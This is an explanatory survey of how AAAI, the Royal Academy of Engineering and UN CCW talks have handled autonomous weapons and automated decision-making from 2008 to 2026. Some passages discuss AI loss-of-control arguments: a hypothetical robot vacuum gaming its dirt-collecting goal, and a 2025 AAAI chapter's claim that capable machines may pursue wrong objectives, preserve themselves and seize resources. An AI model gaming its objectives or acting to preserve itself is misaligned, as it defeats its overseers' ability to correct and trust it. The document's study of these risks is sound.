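# How scientific and engineering societies have responded to autonomous weapons and machine decision-making

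## What scientific societies were asked to judge, and how they can answer

Scientific and engineering societies publish research, set technical standards and advise governments. Since 2008, several of them have studied what happens when machines make decisions without human control. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on this in 2008, and Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering published a report in 2009. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and a group of European computing societies later took up the subject. Other researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons, most visibly in a 2015 open letter.

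Scientific and engineering societies were asked whether a machine in war may select and attack a person when no human has decided on that particular attack. They were also asked whether software may refuse a loan, reject a job applicant or cut off a welfare payment when no official has weighed the case. This civilian practice is usually called automated decision-making.

Autonomous weapons and automated decisions about people both rely on systems that turn sensor readings or personal records into a classification and act on it. Designers cannot foresee every error these systems will make in conditions they did not test. In both settings, a human can be present without deciding anything, like a clerk who approves every score the software produces or an operator with three seconds to accept a target. But a killing cannot be reversed, whereas a refused borrower can complain and perhaps get the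 money. Since 2018, European data protection law has also given people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone.

The law of war also requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Computer scientists can testify about how reliably a program tells a tank from a bus, but their training gives them no special authority on whether a machine should kill a soldier it has correctly identified. Each society had to decide how far beyond the technical question to go.

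### Where an autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a small explosive aircraft that a crew launches towards an area, where it circles and searches for radar signals. When it picks up a signal of a type stored in its memory, it dives on the transmitter and explodes. People choose the area, the time and the kind of target, but not the specific radar, and the Harpy cannot detect whether a hospital stands next to the radar.

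The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships, makes the boundary harder to draw. Once a sailor has switched it to automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, classifies it as a threat and fires, though the crew can still stop it. Read literally, the definition covers the Phalanx as well as the Harpy. Yet navies have relied on such guns for decades, and few people want to ban them. People who would exclude them from the definition argue that the gun is fixed to a ship, fires at objects rather than people, has a short range and has a crew supervising it. These are all matters of degree or of how the gun is used. Later versions of the Phalanx can also fire on small boats, which have people in them.

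States define autonomous weapons very differently. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, counts as autonomous any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. This includes the Phalanx, although the directive exempts supervised local defences of this kind from the special approval that other autonomous weapons need. China proposed a far narrower description at the UN in 2018, and a state could support a ban on weapons that fit it without giving up any it already has. The features China listed included no human control at any point in the mission, no way to stop the weapon, indiscriminate effects and a capacity to learn beyond what people expect.

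By the end of 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets at the UN, had a provisional description of such systems. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes one as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Under the group's rule, no part of the draft had consensus until all of it did. The wording does not by itself distinguish attack from defence, so if states want to treat the Harpy and the Phalanx differently, they will have to do so through rules on use.

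### Control or judgment

Many opponents of autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It means that people should understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for each attack. Supporters usually ask that the operator know what the weapon will treat as a target, that limits on area and time let people foresee what it will encounter, and that someone be able to intervene. There is disagreement about how much of each is enough.

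The same machine can pass or fail such a test depending on where and for how long it is used. A commander who sends a Harpy for ten minutes over a stretch of open sea where the only radars of the listed type belong to enemy warships knows roughly what it will hit. If he sends it over a city for several hours, he does not, although the software is identical. This is one reason a list of forbidden machines would not be enough.

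The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding whether to launch a weapon, whereas "control" suggests continuing influence over the weapon after launch. The word "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive sets no numerical or procedural minimum. American officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that direct human control does not always make an attack more accurate, and that some defences must react faster than a person can. Critics reply that a military can call almost any level appropriate. Both points seem right, which is why the argument over the phrase has lasted so long.

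The directive requires realistic testing. Weapons outside its exemptions also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense may waive that review in cases of urgent military need. Contrary to a common belief, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot. Because it is an internal policy, the department that wrote it can also revise it. How far such a policy can reassure outsiders became a practical question in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over military uses of Anthropic's models.

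At the UN, the two vocabularies have partly merged. The chair of the expert group submitted a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The phrase combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate". The older phrase remained in use, however. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, described a delegation at talks before the March 2026 session that wanted to prohibit systems allowing neither "meaningful human control" nor the new formula.

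### Which bodies can answer

Four kinds of organisation have taken part, and they differ in whom they can claim to represent.

People join the ACM, the IEEE and the AAAI for journals, conferences and professional contacts, whatever they think about war. The larger societies have members in many countries, including university researchers, employees of arms manufacturers and military staff. Such a society has difficulty adopting a view because its members disagree about so much else, but that disagreement also gives weight to any view it does adopt.

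Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical specifications through working groups and ballots. The IEEE also runs a large standards association alongside its work for members, so readers have to check which part of the organisation produced an IEEE document.

National academies elect their fellows for distinction, and governments expect advice from them. One example is the Royal Academy of Engineering, which receives public money. Academies have easier access to ministers than membership societies do, but they speak for a small elite, mostly within one country.

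Campaigning associations of scientists bring together people who already share a political aim. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) began in 2009 with a few academics, and the German association FIfF has organised computer professionals for peace since 1984. Such groups can demand a ban without first persuading a divided membership, but they cannot present that demand as the opinion of the whole profession.

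### What each instrument can do

An organisation's choice of instrument matters as much as its membership, because each one commits different people.

| Instrument | Whose view it states | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study panel | The invited experts | Sort evidence and worries before positions harden | Commit the society or represent members whom nobody invited |
| Committee report | Its authors | Set out an argument at length, with doubts and detail | Count as the society's view unless the governing body adopts it |
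| Position statement | The society, through its governing body | Give legislators and diplomats a view they can cite | Go much further than a divided membership will accept |
| Technical standard | The standards body, after a working group and a ballot | Turn a principle into steps that a buyer can put in a contract | Settle whether anyone should build the weapon |
| Code of ethics | The society, addressing its members | Give an engineer grounds to refuse work, and the society grounds to discipline | Bind governments or people who never joined |
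| Open letter | Each person who signs | Show support quickly and in numbers | Commit the signatories' employers or societies |

Standards are voluntary until a law or a contract requires them. Even then, how far they bind a supplier depends largely on the verb they use. Under the IEEE's drafting rules, a standard states what users "shall" do, a recommended practice what they "should" do, and a guide what they "may" do. Of the three, only a standard sets requirements that a supplier can fail to meet.

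A code of ethics has less force in computing than it appears to, because most programmers need no licence. A programmer whom the ACM expels can keep working, whereas a doctor who loses a medical licence can no longer practise. The code may still matter to an employee who wants to refuse a task and needs to cite more than private conscience.

The most common mistake in reading these texts is to assume they represent more people than they do. For example, a society publishes a committee's report, and a newspaper describes it as the verdict of the country's engineers. To assess any claim about what "the scientists" think of autonomous weapons, readers need to know who voted on the text behind it, if anyone did.

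### The talks in Geneva, 2014–2026

The main forum for states is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016 and decided at the end of 2016 to establish the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017.

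For years the group discussed principles. In 2023 it received the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The last phrase let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same draft. The Dutch chair circulated successive versions from 2024. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported using it that way, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

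The group's mandate was due to end in 2026, and Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* lists that year's sessions as 2–6 March and 31 August to 4 September. In August the UN and the Red Cross appealed to governments ahead of the second session. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a preparatory committee, according to a UN transcript. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but was enough to start negotiations on.

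Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a plan for those negotiations in October, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol within 2027. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Later that month, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. The Red Cross read that resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

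The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems within two years (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The expert group is to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The conference therefore left a treaty possible without giving a mandate to negotiate one.

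By Løvold's account, at about two in the morning, in the final hours of the talks, the text on the screen still read "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", though Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relayed his remarks, gives its replacement as "develop". Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had backed binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them.

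Reactions to the text varied more than descriptions of it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate does go a step beyond the 2023 one, from the elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. But it keeps the consensus rule, so a single government can still stop the result from becoming law.

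Some observers want willing states to leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No objector could block such a treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

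## The AI association AAAI and its 2008–2009 panel on human control of machines

In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a study of how AI might change society in the long run. He wanted researchers to judge, among other things, whether people could lose control of intelligent machines, a fear voiced until then mostly by people outside the field.

Under its terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, the panel was to consider when machines might match or surpass people at various tasks, and what legal, ethical and economic problems would follow. It was also to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and to separate myth from reality in public anxieties. Horvitz also asked whether researchers needed guidelines for their work, and whether anyone should write policies to constrain what autonomous systems do.

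The fear of losing control drew on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who had suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", because each generation would be better than the last at designing the next. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had written of a coming "singularity", a change so large that nobody could predict what would follow. On this view, people would have to solve the problem of control in advance, because afterwards they would not be able to understand the machines.

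The terms do not mention weapons. The panel's main worry was a machine that stops doing what people want, whereas an autonomous weapon can be objectionable even when it does exactly what its owners intend. Still, the question about constraining autonomous systems allowed the panel to discuss weapons.

### Who sat on the panel

The panel had 25 members, and Horvitz chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Nearly all the members were AI researchers at universities or companies, and most worked in the United States or Canada. Margaret Boden came from Britain, Toru Ishida from Japan and Sarit Kraus from Israel. Other members included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind Stanley, the driverless car that won a 2005 desert race organised by the Pentagon's research agency, and Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's deep-learning project two years after the panel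 met.

No military officer, diplomat or arms-control specialist took part. Neither did Vinge or Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had done most to popularise the singularity. Boden, a philosopher as well as a cognitive scientist, was the closest to an outsider. The chairs evidently thought the panel lacked outside expertise, because their report recommended including ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars in later work.

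A panel like this knows as well as anyone what current machines can do, but it also has a stake in what it concludes. In a 2014 memo, Horvitz asked whether anxiety about losing control might slow or even shut down important AI research. That concern does not discredit the panel's judgment, but it is a reason to want to see the panel's arguments as well as its conclusions.

### The meeting at Asilomar

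The members worked in three subgroups for several months by email and telephone. David McAllester led the subgroup on the pace of AI, public concerns, control and guidelines. Milind Tambe's subgroup covered disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law. The members met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's photograph of the meeting shows 19 of the 25 members.

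Biologists had made Asilomar famous in 1975, when they met there to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They had already suspended some of their own experiments, and they left with an agreed set of precautions. The AI panel chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", according to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). But the chairs also liked the symbolism and hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists'.

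The chairs limited the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium and under urgent pressure, because the ability to alter genes was new and advancing fast. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers often found the pace disappointing. The chairs saw other reasons for a study: more systems were in use, people were relying more on automation, and software toolkits would soon give developers outside the research community access to AI methods. Some panellists also thought the public had come to see the matter as urgent, even if researchers did not.

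Selman pointed out another difference some years later. Recombinant DNA experiments posed immediate risks to laboratory workers and the public, and physical containment did much to reduce them, but nobody can physically contain a published algorithm.

### An interim report and no final one

The first public account came on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. Horvitz and Selman moderated an hour-long session in which six panellists presented highlights, according to the programme for IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later the *New York Times* ran an article headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", a headline that nearly reversed what the panel had concluded. The article is one of two press reports that appear in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

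Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August, the same month that Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on autonomous systems. They wrote that the panel's final report "has not yet been issued". The same sentence appears in a 2012 reprint, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in a book of essays on the singularity. A 2026 copy of AAAI's web page on the panel still has only the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and the newspaper coverage. The panel therefore very likely never issued a final report.

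The surviving record is a summary of a few pages by two people, with no signatures from the other 23 panelists and no record of a vote, which limits how much weight the findings can bear. Phrases such as "some panelists" and "overall skeptical" do not show how large the majority was. AAAI labels the document a report from the panel chairs.

### What the three subgroups found

McAllester's subgroup reviewed claims about an intelligence explosion, the singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The panel was sceptical of all three. The subgroup thought futurists and the public dwelt on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the more ordinary problems of using AI. It suggested that researchers tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turn attention to shorter-term challenges that people could act on.

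Despite their scepticism, panellists agreed on the value of more research into "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely and how dangerous its different versions would be. The subgroup looked at existing attempts to write rules for autonomous systems, some of which resembled formal versions of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Horvitz and Selman reported no proposed rules from the panel itself, although its terms of reference had raised that possibility. They also gave no dates for future advances.

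The subgroup on shorter-term challenges dealt more directly with automated decision-making. It called for AI methods that protect privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty, and "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control". Horvitz later illustrated the difficulty of such transitions with China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 an engine on this Boeing 747 lost power, and the autopilot compensated for the imbalance until the captain switched it off. The aircraft then rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. The captain was formally in control throughout, but he took over without knowing how much the autopilot had been doing. A weapons operator who has a few seconds to approve a target may be in a similar position.

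The same subgroup warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI. Malware could learn about its victims over a long period, reason about them and then act in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case in 2009, but the panel favoured research on defences before there was evidence of attacks. Later events have probably supported this warning more than anything else in the interim report. By 2025, a later AAAI panel had described romance scams in which software changes the scammer's face during a video call.

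Waltz's subgroup considered who should be liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and whether existing law was adequate. It also discussed machines that imitate feelings, for example by appearing to care for someone. The interim report's only mention of weapons came from this subgroup's work. The chairs wrote that systems "might one-day" make high-stakes decisions, or advise people on them, and gave medical therapy and "the targeting of weapons" as examples.

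"One day" was an odd phrase, since the Phalanx gun and the Harpy were already in service. The chairs almost certainly knew about such weapons. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz wrote that weapon systems had used AI methods for decades, including for targeting, with varying degrees of autonomy. The panel probably left existing weapons out because it was focused on distant futures. The interim report also does not discuss the law of war, whether a person must approve an attack, or what a researcher should do when a military sponsor asks for help.

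### Was the reassurance justified?

Early critics complained, with some justification, that the panel had reassured everyone without giving its reasons. The subgroup on control wanted researchers to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but Horvitz and Selman did not include it. They gave no probability estimate and did not answer Good's argument that machines could improve their own design.

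The panelists came closest to giving a reason when they remarked that AI had advanced gradually for decades and had often disappointed the people working on it, so a sudden leap seemed unlikely. That is a fair argument from experience, but it is weaker against Good than it looks, because his explosion begins only when machines become skilled enough at designing machines. One would expect slow progress before that point whether he was right or wrong.

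The advice was also hard to reconcile with the research agenda. If the field still needed to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood, researchers had little basis for assuring the public that one was unlikely. However, people often have good grounds to doubt a claim before they can analyse it exactly, and the panel did ask for work on verification that would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion was likely.

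Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, wrote a commentary for the 2012 reprint. He attributed the panel's caution to disappointment in the field, which had not achieved the breakthrough it expected and had settled for a narrow idea of AI. He argued that a breakthrough might still come fairly soon, and that researchers should ask in advance how long people would be able to steer such a technology and how to keep it from adversaries. Dismissing these scenarios, he wrote, might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He mentioned deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple units, as an example of promising work. In a milder commentary, Vinge agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was valuable, and he thought it the most important measure for a good outcome.

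In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after Asilomar, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the subject needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. Since then, he said, "a good fraction" of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Earlier planning and reasoning methods had relied on being given a description of the world, and Selman described Thrun's car as having driven around "blind". Once systems could see and hear, decades of older techniques became usable in real settings.

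Selman added that the field had not predicted this advance. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but many researchers had abandoned them, and the field had lacked the computing power and data they needed by several orders of magnitude. This weakens the argument from pace more than Arel's objection does. The panel had expected gradual progress because past progress had been gradual, yet within a few years one of its own chairs was describing dramatic acceleration. This shows that in 2009 the leading people in the field could not see five years ahead, though it does not show that an intelligence explosion is coming.

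The change was under way by August 2013, when the IJCAI conference held a 90-minute panel subtitled "What If We Succeed?". Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired it, and the speakers included former AAAI president Henry Kautz, Thrun and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. Sandberg represented the kind of outside opinion that had been missing at Asilomar. Another speaker, Bryson, remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial" (*IJCAI 2013 Panel*, 2013).

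Selman also suggested that AI researchers could agree on a ban on developing autonomous lethal drones, even though they had no consensus on what to do about human-level AI. Restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed much the same autonomy. For the wider problem, he preferred technical safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate program to monitor it.

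### Stanford's study and the 2015 research agenda

Horvitz concluded that one panel in one year could not deal with the questions raised at Asilomar. Early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a standing committee with rotating members that would recruit a new study panel every five years. Each panel would spend about a year assessing AI's effects and then publish recommendations. The first two panels reported in 2016 and 2021.

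The programme belongs to Stanford, not AAAI, but members of the 2009 panel shaped it. Four of the seven members of its first standing committee had sat on that panel: Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee. The programme repeats its study, so later reports can correct earlier ones. This fixed one obvious defect of the AAAI study, which was done only once.

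"AI and warfare" is one of the 18 topics in Horvitz's memo. He asked what new kinds of autonomy in targeting might emerge as rival states competed, and whether new conventions should govern autonomous decisions in weaponry. In 2009 the subject had received only half a sentence. The interim report had also recommended telling people that the feared outcomes of losing control were improbable, whereas Horvitz now asked whether they were possible and how they might arise. He still expected that studies might calm the public by showing that some dangers were infeasible.

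Grosz's recollection of the panel differs somewhat from the chairs' report. Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed among the panel's findings technical surprises that might produce a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as her example. She also reported "differences of opinion within AI community" about disruption and loss of control. Neither point is prominent in the interim report, which emphasises shared scepticism. Grosz was speaking six years later, when deep learning had become widely known, so hindsight may have influenced her list. But the two chairs, writing a short summary, also quite possibly understated some dissent.

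A second successor to the panel is a research agenda published in AAAI's *AI Magazine* at the end of 2015. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described their paper as "a natural continuation" of the AAAI panel and similar efforts. The paper accompanied an open letter supporting such research, which more than 8,000 people signed. That letter is separate from the 2015 open letter that called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

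The paper contains the argument about risk that the interim report lacked. Russell and his co-authors wrote that "few would argue with great confidence that the probability" of machines surpassing people "is negligible", given how badly experts had done with such predictions. They did not claim that it would happen soon. Ernest Rutherford, for instance, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. To justify a modest amount of safety research, the probability need only be more than negligible, just as a householder insures against a fire that will probably never happen. This argument is compatible with the 2009 panel's judgment that the radical outcomes were unlikely.

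They also explained why verification, which the 2009 panel had recommended in a sentence, is difficult. A proof about an autonomous system shows that if the environment satisfies assumption φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirement ψ. Even with a valid proof, the system can do harm if the assumption is false in the real world or the requirement is the wrong one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible could empty its container on the floor and collect the same dirt again. Nobody can prove that a requirement captures what people want, because what people want has no formal definition to check the requirement against.

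This also applies to weapons such as the Harpy. Suppose an engineer proves that the Harpy dives only on radar signals stored in its memory. The proof is of little use if a civilian installation transmits a similar signal, because that breaks the assumption about the environment. It is also of little use if the enemy has parked its radar beside a hospital, because the requirement that the Harpy satisfies left out bystanders.

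The paper's discussion of autonomous weapons consists mostly of questions. It asks whether such weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether states could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them and then enforce the ban, how particular people in the chain of command could remain responsible, and how "meaningful human control" should be defined. It also asks whether the weapons would make leaders more willing to fight or would cause accidental wars. On the technical side, it says that retaining meaningful human control over vehicles and weapons "may be desirable" and that engineering work is needed to maintain it. This was reasonable for a research agenda and much more specific than anything from Asilomar, but it did not commit AAAI to a view.

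### The 2025 panel

AAAI convened another presidential panel in 2024, led by Francesca Rossi of IBM. She chose 24 researchers to join her, and seven of the 25 members had served on the 2008–2009 panel, including Horvitz and Selman. They held monthly calls from the summer of 2024, met in person for a day in January 2025 and published their report in March. It has 17 chapters, and Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, notes that each includes a section on community opinion.

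That section draws on a survey, which was the main improvement in method since 2009. AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 53% were in North America. The sample is small for the field. Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) reports that AAAI's conference in Singapore drew 10,000 people that year. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and the published percentages suggest that only about 160 of them, a third of the sample, answered the questions on ethics and safety. Those who did probably care more about ethics than their colleagues do.

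Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. The chapter's main takeaways include a warning that AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons are threats that "require immediate attention". In the body, they wrote that autonomous weapons "have arrived in force", citing an article on drones in Ukraine. They also observed that researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about future catastrophe had long been united in opposing lethal autonomous weapons.

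In the chapter, Conitzer and Russell proposed neither a ban nor a required level of human control. Their list of research challenges covers alignment, responsibility for systems with many suppliers, and ethical review of research, but not weapons. Their summary of the survey gives no figure for weapons. Respondents' leading ethical concerns were misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%). About 61% favoured regulation as a way to make AI safer, but the summary does not indicate whether they had military systems in mind.

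The contrast with 2009 is sharper on loss of control. AAAI's first panel had wanted to reassure the public about this scenario, while Conitzer and Russell, in a chapter from the second, presented it as a serious concern. They quoted Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that people should expect machines to take control. They argued that people find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so a very capable machine may well pursue the wrong ones, and that almost any objective gives it a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

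They also explained the earlier reticence. AI had gone through several "winters", when funding and reputation collapsed after researchers promised too much. The field learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. This fits Selman's account, in which the 2009 panel had found the warnings too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". It also suggests that the scepticism came partly from professional habit and only partly from examining the arguments.

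A note at the front of the 2025 report describes its findings as the opinions of the panel members. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), an American report based partly on discussions with AAAI fellows, was meant to complement the AAAI report. In May 2026 AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, told Association Adviser that the panel's report was "not finished" and that more chapters would follow. Video discussions of selected chapters were still running in June, as AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel AI agents* (2026) shows.

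### AAAI's official position on weapons

AAAI appears never to have adopted a position statement on autonomous weapons. Its website lists two policy reports, both from the 1990s, one on America's information infrastructure and the other addressed to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The two presidential panels have their own pages, but the site's menu has no entry for a statement on weapons. This is weak evidence, since a resolution could be recorded in old minutes and not posted online, though a society that had taken a position on such a public question would normally make the text easy to find.

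The association did have a suitable body for drafting one, the AAAI Committee on AI Impact and Ethical Issues, which Russell and his co-authors mentioned as recently announced in their 2015 paper. Many AI researchers signed that year's open letter against autonomous weapons, but as individuals. Selman may have been right that the field could agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but AAAI does not seem to have put the question to its members.

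## The Royal Academy of Engineering's 2009 report on autonomous systems

In August 2009 Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering published a 15-page report, *Autonomous Systems*. It discusses self-driving cars and homes that monitor their occupants, which were much closer to market than the machines that had worried AAAI's panel. The hardest question it raises is who should be held responsible when such a machine kills someone.

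The Academy's Engineering Ethics Working Group commissioned the report, which Natasha McCarthy of the Academy's staff wrote up from a roundtable discussion among invited experts. Three of the 15 listed participants worked in defence: Lambert Dopping-Hepenstal of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, who also sat on the ethics group; Mike Steeden of the government's defence research laboratory; and William Bardo of a defence technology centre for autonomous systems. Others came from the Highways Agency, IBM, and university departments of computing, engineering and ageing. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, is listed separately as a contributor. The participant list includes no insurer, although insurance turned out to be one of the main obstacles.

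The document is a committee report rather than a position statement. McCarthy introduced it as an account of a discussion. It contains no vote and almost never links an opinion to a person, so readers cannot tell which views the participants shared. Journalists nonetheless presented its views as the Academy's. The Register's *Scientists ponder rules and ethics of robo helpers*, published the same day as the report, described what "the Academy concludes".

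### Four grades of control

McCarthy described four grades of system. People have full or partial control of a controlled system, such as an ordinary car. A supervised system, such as a programmed lathe, follows its operator's instructions. An automatic system, such as a lift, carries out fixed functions with no operator. Autonomous systems "are adaptive, learn and can make 'decisions'". The grades form a continuum.

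The Academy's scale mixes up how much people intervene with how much the machine learns. A lift has no operator, yet it ranks below a learning robot that a surgeon watches throughout an operation. This matters for weapons because the Harpy, which follows fixed rules, would be classed as merely automatic, like the lift.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Innovation in autonomous systems* (2015) uses a different definition. It defines an autonomous system as one whose next operation depends on the outcome of the last, or on conditions the system measures itself. This definition includes autopilots, washing machines and the Harpy.

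### Driverless vehicles

The Royal Academy of Engineering set out the order in which it expected vehicle technologies to arrive but gave no dates. Devices that warn the driver would come first, then devices that react to the warning, then cars that exchange information with each other and with the road's operators. The last stage would be the automated highway, where a system would manage speeds, stopping distances and routes. Fully driverless cars might not be a significant part of traffic "for some time", though convoys of heavy lorries were potentially nearer. McCarthy pointed to the Pentagon's desert and city races as evidence that the technology was closer than people thought. The law was further behind, and nobody would have been able to insure a driverless car.

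Most of the other barriers followed from the idea of a managed highway. Drivers of older cars might find some routes closed to them, and replacing the national fleet could take ten years. Automation is easiest to introduce on a metro with a single operator and harder on a railway where one company owns the track and several others run trains on it. It would be harder still on roads used by millions of privately owned cars.

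The report recommended that government consult the public before anyone invested in infrastructure, start thinking early about regulation, and consider how to change the law on blame for accidents. It also called for a debate about who could use the records that autonomous cars would keep of people's journeys.

By 2026, Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo operated in more than 15 American cities and completed over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026). No central system steers these cars, and they share the road with older vehicles. The Academy had allowed for a more gradual route, in which individual drivers bought collision-avoidance devices, but it expected government to turn even that into a unified system eventually.

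Motorways have also proved a less obvious place to introduce driverless cars than they seemed in 2009. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from motorways after several incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo then suspended motorway rides nationwide but continued to serve city streets elsewhere in the country.

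The Academy's legal forecast has been more accurate in Britain. Uber and the British company Wayve opened London's first robotaxi service in September 2026, with a person still in the driving seat. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars hold private hire licences, which require a human driver. A separate legal route for driverless taxis had opened in May, but the service did not use it. The Academy was right that the law would hold these vehicles back, though changing the law was evidently not enough to remove the driver.

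### Smart homes and artificial companions

The technology for smart homes already existed in 2009 and had "crept up on us", according to the report. A home could learn its occupant's habits, raise the alarm if she had not got out of bed, and order food when the fridge was empty. Artificial companions were less advanced, but shopping centres in Japan were using robots to amuse children, and Britain's health service had an approved online counselling programme, Beat the Blues. The report also counted the virtual world Second Life as autonomous on the grounds that all societies are, but that definition is too broad to be useful.

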